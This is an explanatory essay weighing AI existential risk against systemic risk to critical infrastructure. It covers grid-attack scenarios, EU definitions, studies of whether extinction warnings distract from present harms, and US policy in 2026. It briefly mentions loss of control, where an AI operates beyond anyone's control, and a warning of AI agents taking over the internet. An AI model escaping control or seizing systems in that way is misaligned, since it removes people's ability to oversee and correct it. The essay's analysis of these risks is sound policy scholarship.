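# Existential risk and systemic risk from AI, and the resilience of critical infrastructure: whether the concerns are compatible

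## Existential risk, systemic risk and resilience

Two concerns about artificial intelligence (AI), existential risk and systemic risk to critical infrastructure, often appear as rivals in public debate. Existential risk is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Systemic risk to critical infrastructure is the possibility that an attack or a malfunction involving AI starts a failure in electricity, water, payments, hospitals or software that spreads from one service to the next. People concerned about systemic risk usually ask for resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions and recover. The question of whether the two concerns are compatible is partly about attention and money, partly about moral priority and partly about engineering, and people who disagree about it often have different parts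 in mind.

### An attack on a power grid

Both concerns extend to AI-assisted attacks on power grids. The precedent is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) identifies as the first documented attack on critical industrial control equipment to cause a large-scale blackout. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a possible regional attack in the United States on a mid-size electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers. In this scenario, the attackers gain a foothold in the distributor's control systems ahead of a future crisis, then cause outages lasting several hours to several days. Tens of thousands of customers lose power, and the effects reach hospitals, telecoms and local factories.

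Some preparation for such attacks is already under way. In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unnamed actors were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, breakers and valves. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that, as of March, the US grid had not suffered a large-scale breach.

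GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* analyses a much larger version, an attack that does $100 billion of damage. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates that this would require cutting power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Such figures are rough, and Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises an older scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million people lose power but losses could reach a trillion dollars.

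People concerned with resilience look at what happens after essential services fail. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a scenario in which people cannot withdraw money or buy petrol, phone lines are dead, and hospitals are running out of backup power. The practical questions are how long the generators last, whether staff can run the network by hand, and how fast the utility can restart, and these are much the same whether or not an AI system wrote the malicious code.

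Somebody concerned with existential risk would see the same blackout as a disaster that humanity would survive, and would worry more about the AI system behind it. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to the $100 billion attack. The main difficulty is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and GovAI argues that an AI system that let unskilled attackers do this would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. On that reading, the attack would be a sign of how capable AI systems had become. It would raise concerns about who can use them and about loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. GovAI nonetheless concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly countermeasures tailored to it, and that attacks of around $10 billion, which look considerably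 easier, may give more useful thresholds. An analyst who focuses on AI capabilities therefore also has reason to study the smaller blackouts that utility engineers deal with.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Torres, 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). Bostrom classified risks by scope and intensity. Existential risks are transgenerational in scope, meaning that the harm reaches everyone who could exist in future, and terminal in intensity.

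Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to "premature" extinction and to the potential for "desirable" development. Because of the word "desirable", the definition also covers futures in which people survive but remain permanently in a bad condition. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, defines existential risk in terms of humanity rather than all intelligent life originating on Earth. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows Ord, defining the risk as extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Bostrom's wording would arguably not cover human extinction if other intelligent life from Earth survived, whereas Ord's would.

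A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Existential risk differs in that the harm is permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the moral effect of this distinction, arguing that Bostrom's scheme puts planetary-scale historical violence in a lesser category and excludes genocide from existential risk by definition. The objection does not show that the distinction is confused, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a harm is not grave because it is not existential.

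By these definitions, the regional blackout is neither existential nor globally catastrophic. Neither is GovAI's example of 100 million people losing power for a week, since it affects one country and is temporary. Either outage could still contribute to existential risk indirectly. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive path to existential catastrophe, a single abrupt event, from an accumulative path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes collapse.

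### Two meanings of systemic risk

In the study of networks, a systemic risk is a risk that failure in one part of a connected system spreads to much of the whole. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, starts from a very simple model of dependence. Suppose that a system needs all of its N components, and that component i fails independently with probability F<sub>i</sub>. The probability that the system fails is then

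1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>).

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system that needs all its components has about a 10 per cent chance of failing when it has ten of them, and about a 63 per cent chance when it has a hundred. Manheim uses farming to show how dependencies have changed. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals now needs satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers, and a neighbour cannot lend replacements for those.

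Components of real infrastructure often have substitutes, which makes the risk lower than in the model. But one component's failure can also cause others to fail, which raises the risk and which the model leaves out by assuming independence. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that failures usually escalate through electricity and information technology, because almost every other service relies on them. A system is fragile if it tends to fail badly under shocks it was not designed for, and Manheim worries that efficiency and complexity make systems more fragile.

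The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those shown by the most advanced of these models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of firms that build on a model and pass it on. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises the vagueness of "high-impact" and "significant impact", which can leave the risk's source and extent unclear.

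An AI system can pose systemic risk in one sense but not the other. Suppose that a utility uses a narrow AI program, built only to balance electricity supply and demand within milliseconds. The program misreads an unusual situation and disconnects several lines; mobile masts lose power, and then emergency services lose contact with their crews. This is systemic risk in the network sense but not in the AI Act's sense, because the program is not a general-purpose model. The Act still covers such a program if it serves as a safety component in electricity supply. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that AI of this kind counts as "high-risk" and carries duties such as robustness, monitoring and human oversight. Conversely, a leading general-purpose model might harm fundamental rights through thousands of products without a failure in one causing a failure in another, which would be systemic risk only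 in the Act's sense.

### From protection to resilience

Critical infrastructure consists of the assets and services on which vital functions of society depend. The governing text in the European Union is *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), and the AI Act borrows its definition. Under that definition, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, critical infrastructure can be an asset, a facility, equipment, a network or a system, or a part of any of these. Whether something qualifies depends on what it is used for. The European Parliament's *Resilience of critical entities* (2022) refers to essential services that are crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, and the environment. Sharma and Pursiainen count eleven sectors under the Directive, including energy, drinking water, health,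 banking, food and space.

The Directive replaced a 2008 law that dealt only with protecting infrastructure. According to its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2020)829*, a 2019 evaluation found that operations had become so interconnected across borders that measures for individual assets could not prevent every disruption. A well-guarded substation, for example, can still lose power when the network around it fails. Lawmakers therefore shifted the emphasis towards keeping services running. They defined resilience broadly, to include the ability to prevent, protect against, absorb and recover from an incident.

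| | Aim | At an electricity utility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Keep the shock away | Update controllers and take them off the internet | Does little once an attacker is inside |
| Robustness | Carry on unchanged under the shock | Spare line capacity, so that the loss of one line goes unnoticed | Gives way when the shock exceeds the design |
| Resilience | Lose some function, keep the essential part, recover | Manual operation, priority supply for hospitals, a rehearsed restart | Costs money in years when nothing happens |

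Manheim uses computer networks to show why robustness alone may not be enough. Engineers have made these networks very reliable against the faults they expect, but they keep only as many backups as the planned level of reliability requires, which leaves no spare capacity beyond that level. Protective measures can also cause problems. US officials linked the rush to install software updates with several recent outages, including one in air traffic, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that recounts Financial Times reporting.

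Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, told SC Media, in *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, that local teams need help containing breaches and keeping public services running because not every intrusion can be prevented. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected large AI-driven attacks that defenders could not fully stop, but called them "likely recoverable if we prepare". Both are opinions, and Barlet's company sells security products, but they fit the reasoning behind the Directive.

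The design principles of redundancy and diversity recur in this work. Redundancy means having more than one component that can perform the same function. Diversity means performing that function in ways different enough that one fault does not disable them all. It guards against common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a dependency.

### Timing and certainty

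When a harm would occur is a separate question from how good the evidence for it is. Writers often confuse the two by calling the infrastructure concern "near-term" and the existential one "far-future", and then treating the first as certain and the second as speculative.

Some near-term harms are well documented. Adevărul reports that Charl van der Walt of Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. Not all the recent cases involved AI, and his team found no fully automated attack coordinated by AI. Other near-term harms are conjecture. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI company Elicit, thinks AI-powered attacks could plausibly target power, banking or water within a year. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that there is no evidence that an attack able to disable these services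 together is imminent. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, many industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within six to twelve months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, which one security executive called "far-fetched".

Distant harms also vary in how well established they are. Kasirzadeh lists supervolcanic eruptions among the natural causes of existential catastrophe. Geologists know that such eruptions have happened, though the next may be many thousands of years away. Manheim's hypothesis that collapse approaches certainty if technological development continues indefinitely also concerns the distant future, but he presents it as dependent on assumptions that could prove false.

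An appeal to certainty therefore supports work against today's extortion gangs and attacks on controllers much more strongly than it supports preparing for the blackout of 100 million people in GovAI's scenario. The existential concern can also be near-term, as it is for someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, although the evidence for that is uncertain.

### Three questions about compatibility

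Whether the concerns compete for attention and money is an empirical question about newspapers, legislatures and budgets. According to Adevărul, Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that talk of catastrophes caused by fully independent AI can distract from attacks that are already happening. This is a claim of crowding out, which means that attention to one concern causes another to lose attention or resources. A decline in attention or resources that merely coincides with talk of extinction would not prove crowding out.

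Whether one concern should outrank the other depends on how much weight extinction deserves against smaller and likelier harms, so counting headlines or grants cannot settle it. Manheim cites Bostrom's view that preventing extinction is a current moral priority, but notes that its exact relative importance remains unclear.

A measure against either existential or systemic risk may reduce the other, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so each measure needs its own assessment. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that focusing on the discrete causes of extinction narrows the range of policies people consider. Manheim likewise finds that taking fragility seriously leads to some conclusions "exactly contrary to" Bostrom's.

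Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Two programmes that share a fixed budget compete for money even if everyone thinks they are equally important. A person may rank preventing extinction far above a reliable water supply and still find no competition between them, because water companies buy spare pumps with money from customers' bills that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety.

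How people rank the risks is also a poor guide to which remedies they support. Someone who puts extinction first may still fund backup communications if these would also help in an AI emergency, and may sign the same list of measures as someone with the opposite priorities. They would still compete for funds, because each would have other projects in mind. The first might want research on controlling AI systems and the second security staff for small utilities, and both might apply to the same foundation.

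Remedies can also conflict where money is plentiful, because a larger budget for either concern would not settle who should have access to the most capable AI systems. A government that fears extinction may favour nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can build or use these systems. A small utility may want to use the same systems to find flaws in its software before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because, as Adevărul reports, the model was so effective at discovering security flaws that it needed further safeguards.

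## Whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and company heads signed it. Within weeks, many critics replied that such warnings distract people from the harms that AI already causes.

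### The argument in four premises

Few critics spell the argument out, but to reach its conclusion it needs four premises:

1. Attention is finite.
2. The attention that extinction receives comes from the present harms of AI, and not from unrelated matters.
3. A harm that loses attention also loses work, such as research, regulation and repairs.
4. The lost work was worth more than whatever the warnings achieved.

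The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, if someone reads an article about extinction instead of one about football, her concern about insecure water systems does not fall, even though her attention is finite. Whether less attention leads to less work depends largely on government budgets, and the relative worth of that work is a moral question. Researchers have tested the first two premises, which are about what people notice and worry about.

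The critics do not all rely on the same premises. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). Both arguments concern who gains influence, and both could hold even if attention were unlimited.

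In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, compared the extinction warnings to a ghost story and said they were hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. The AI researcher Deborah Raji said the same month that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff repeated the charge throughout 2025, with the concentration of economic and computing power as the neglected harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that once policymakers take the arrival of human-level AI for granted, that assumption constrains all their other choices.

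*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. It argues that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics cannot consider every risk at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so the public tends to focus on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from current concerns about AI. They include cybersecurity among those concerns, which is closely related to protecting infrastructure.

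"Necessarily" is too strong, because even if attention is finite, warnings of extinction could draw it from subjects other than cybersecurity. The essay lists climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as other subjects likely to lose attention, and any attention taken from those is not taken from the present harms of AI. Richards and colleagues also accept that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety in general, although they worry that such an emotive subject may backfire. If it does draw people in, present harms could get more attention too.

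They also claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, but that putting known risks first does not impair work on extinction. Finite attention cannot explain this difference, because attention given to either risk is unavailable for the other. Their reason seems to be that work on current problems, such as manipulation by AI systems, would also help prevent extinction. That may be true of some problems, but it is a claim about remedies and would need separate evidence.

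Robert Lee of Dragos was still making this argument in 2026, about cyberattacks already under way. Other critics that year instead disputed the probability of extinction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, called the arguments for doomsday "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. Whether the warnings are accurate is a separate question from whether they distract from present harms.

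### Finite worry and finite attention

Most research on whether worry about one threat displaces worry about another is about climate change. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls as other worries rise. Studies of the 2008 recession gave this idea some support, finding that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States as the economy worsened.

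The covid-19 pandemic was a harder test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a very small amount, 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that people were causing it. Asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose covid-19.

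Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020, even though people worried about climate change about as much as before. Competition from covid-19 may not explain the whole fall. The earlier period included the mass climate protests of 2019, and if people tweeted more during lockdown, the share for any older subject would have dropped.

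Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in several countries. As attention to covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention, and report only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. This matters for the argument about extinction because its first premise is about attention, while most of the surveys cited against it measure worry.

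Other results are less reassuring. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the research and finds it mixed. One team found a small decline in concern about climate change in Norway during the pandemic, while another found that concern rose in several European countries. In a large survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, mentioning covid-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. Critics of extinction warnings fear a similar effect, in which a reminder of one threat reduces support for action on another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, also calls the evidence mixed.

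Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own study comes from wartime Ukraine, where an immediate threat could have displaced concern about a slower one. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 2,014 adults by telephone in September and October 2023, asking how far the war had changed their lives and how much they worried about experiencing climate-related weather in the next three years. People who said the war had changed their lives completely were more worried about the weather. Their odds of reporting high rather than low concern were 2.35 times those of people who reported relatively little impact. In simple percentages the gap is smaller, at about 56 per cent against 44 per cent.

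Worry may therefore spread from one threat to another, a possibility that *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls the affect-generalisation hypothesis. The Ukrainian survey is only weak evidence for it, because the institute questioned each person once, during a drought, and a generally anxious person might give high answers to both questions. Błaszczyk and Dyczek acknowledge that without pre-war data they cannot tell whether the war changed anyone's mind.

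It is also unclear how far this applies to AI. Covid-19 and climate change are separate subjects, whereas extinction and a disabled hospital network could both result from the same technology. A warning about one might remind people of the other or make it seem trivial by comparison.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, including the hypothesis that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Registering hypotheses in advance makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

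Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with short opening texts, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

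Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The company Prolific supplied the participants, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

The main analysis uses three ratings. For "capability", respondents rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a harm. For "likelihood", they rated whether the harm would occur within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 used only the capability rating. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this rating might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it is, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

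The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. P is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted P allows for the number of hypotheses tested, because dozens of tests will produce some low values by chance. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
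|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
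| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing existential catastrophe, so they were evidently paying attention. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harms also went up, though only the increase in Study 1 remained significant after adjustment. The ratings should have gone down if the distraction argument were right about individual readers.

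The exception is the impact of immediate harms in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated that impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. Reading about the end of humanity could plausibly make a biased hiring program seem less significant. But the result did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive. The reported P of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a small decline but not one as large as in Study 2.

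However, Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in Study 3 was American. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, whereas in Study 3 each person rated all the statements. Either difference might have affected the results. The decline in Study 2 was probably due to chance or a peculiarity of that study, but it is worth testing again in Britain.

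Participants in Study 3 thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction warnings were therefore competing with worries about immediate harms that people already held quite firmly.

One limit of the experiments is that participants saw five headlines once, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The studies also asked about petitions, but the published test of distraction relies on ratings of concern, and people who say they are concerned do not necessarily act. The answers also date from the first half of 2024, well before several AI executives endorsed slowing the technology's development, which the Los Angeles Times credits with intensifying the debate in 2026.

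Another difficulty is that ratings do not force participants to choose between risks. A participant can rate both extinction and misinformation a nine, but a newspaper editor with one front page, or a minister with one free afternoon, has to put one first. The experiments are therefore a better test of whether people's worry is limited than of whether their attention is.

The results also provide little evidence about infrastructure. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, not disruptions to electricity, water or payments. Warnings of extinction might reduce concern about blackouts more than concern about these harms, because most people have fewer settled opinions about industrial controllers than about losing their jobs, and weaker opinions may be easier to displace. Researchers could test this by adding a few statements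 about infrastructure to the same design.

### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make respondents choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, the researchers asked 1,063 people in the United States which short messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

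Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, although they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect.

Extinction risk motivates so few people that it seems unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar pattern in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. In their surveys of five countries, people ranked AI itself low among important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment.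 If AI has only a small share of public attention, either concern could draw attention from subjects other than AI.

The test measures only which messages people prefer, so it cannot show whether an extinction message weakens the response to a message about jobs. It also had no theme on infrastructure. A message that does not impress the public can still impress ministers, the group that critics such as Whittaker worry about most.

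Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want to reduce catastrophic risk, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with the risks of AI. They advise others who share their aim to campaign on jobs and children instead. They argue that pressure over everyday harms could produce independent audits, safety testing and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, though they admit it might equally result in age limits for chatbots. If they are right, concern about everyday harms, which has more public support, helps efforts to prevent catastrophe, whereas in the distraction argument the two concerns compete.

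### Attention after the 2023 warnings

The effects of extinction warnings are harder to determine outside an experiment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites one attempt, an analysis of public data from 2023. It compared search interest, the follower counts of prominent critics, new policies and charitable grants before that spring's warnings and in the months afterwards. The analysis is now dated, but few people on either side of the debate had looked at data at all.

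Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were more frequent after the warnings than before. Critics who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender each had a sudden jump. Grants continued too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. In October 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November is a partial counterexample, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

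ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular, so interest in present harms could have risen even if extinction warnings were drawing attention away from them. The analysis tried to account for this with a simple causal model of search data from January 2022 onwards, in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each present harm. Once general interest is held constant, any remaining relationship between interest in existential risk and interest in a present harm counts as the effect of one on the other.

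Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by only 0.1, but the confidence interval excluded zero. The results therefore show slight signs of substitution on two topics and of the opposite on others.

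These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else influences both kinds of search, which the author admits is false. Journalists who become more interested in the dangers of AI will write about extinction and bias in the same week, which would hide any substitution between them. Grants also take months to arrange, so those of 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people concerned with existential risk. The analysis again did not cover infrastructure, as the present harms in the search data were bias, ethics, copyright and autonomous weapons.

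Swoboda and colleagues use this evidence in a philosophical assessment of the distraction argument as it appears in the media. The version they assess, much like Nature's, is more about influence than finite attention. In this version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies steer debate towards future risks, and leading politicians to legislate for the future. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

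They think the causal claims are the weak part. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives already had money and influence, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

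This is persuasive against the claim that talk of extinction created the power of technology companies. It is less persuasive on attention, because a few examples of politicians acting on current harms cannot show how much more they might have done otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction. They suggest that someone worried about present harms might try to remove bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that work ineffective. This concession is more notable because the paper is not from a neutral party: Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

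At least one well-known critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said he had thought for more than a year that he had been wrong. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments test, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby over policy. He did not think the warnings had distracted those coalitions either, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they did not want to work together.

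*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but says that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. A regulator could neglect water companies in this way even if all its staff said in a survey that an attack on the water supply was a serious threat.

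## Whether catastrophe planning takes policy attention and money from infrastructure

Warnings of extinction could change what governments and foundations do even if they barely change what the public worries about. The third premise of the distraction argument is that people do less about a harm when it gets less attention. For infrastructure, that would mean less work such as warning water companies about intruders, replacing insecure controllers and paying for backup systems. Officials, legislators, grantmakers and company boards decide how much of this work gets done.

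### What would count as evidence

Catastrophe planning has crowded out infrastructure work only if the infrastructure work declined after the planning grew, a decision or shortage connects the two, and nothing else explains the decline better. Clear cases would be a foundation closing a programme on hospital generators to pay for research on loss of control over AI, or an agency moving its power-grid specialists to testing AI models.

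When infrastructure work is not done, it can be hard to tell from outside whether catastrophe planning drew away the money and attention or the work was simply neglected. Warnings of catastrophe caused the failure only if the work would have been done without them. If a town has put off replacing its pump controllers since 2015, the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk did not cause the delay, and ending such statements would not get the controllers replaced.

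Infrastructure can also lose attention and money to priorities unrelated to AI, such as tax cuts or border control. That is crowding out too, but it does not support the argument that planning for extinction takes attention and money from infrastructure.

### Washington's attention before November 2026

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column from November 2026, reports on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Brace for More Outages* (2026), all of them expected constant, highly disruptive attacks on businesses and critical infrastructure over the following 18 months. The group ranged from people who want AI developed as fast as possible to people who want to shut it down, which suggests that the harshest critics of AI take attacks on infrastructure as seriously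 as everyone else does.

According to Zahra Najafi's Persian summary for Iran's Young Journalists Club, the column also said that until October the White House and Congress had concentrated mainly on safety regulation and data centres, not on the immediate risk of cyberattacks. By late November, the White House's task force on superintelligence was looking into reports of possible intrusions almost every day and struggling to work out how large the danger was.

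This is some of the most direct support for the distraction argument, but it is limited. One of the two subjects said to have occupied Washington was data centres, and disputes about those are mostly about electricity, land and jobs. The other, "safety regulation", covers much besides extinction. The claim is also two journalists' judgement of what officials were paying attention to, which is weaker evidence than a count of staff, hearings or money.

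The US government had also acted on cyberattacks before October. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* calls the first step in a national security framework for the most advanced AI. The order tells the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to use classified tests to determine which models are dangerous enough to need special treatment, and it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and pushes for defensive AI tools to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

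A month later the government launched Gold Eagle, an initiative in which AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share information about flaws that advanced models discover and coordinate fixes. Dinheiro Vivo's *CEOs de grandes empresas juntam-se em iniciativa para trabalhar riscos da IA*, a Portuguese account of Reuters reporting, describes it as part of closer coordination with industry on AI risks.

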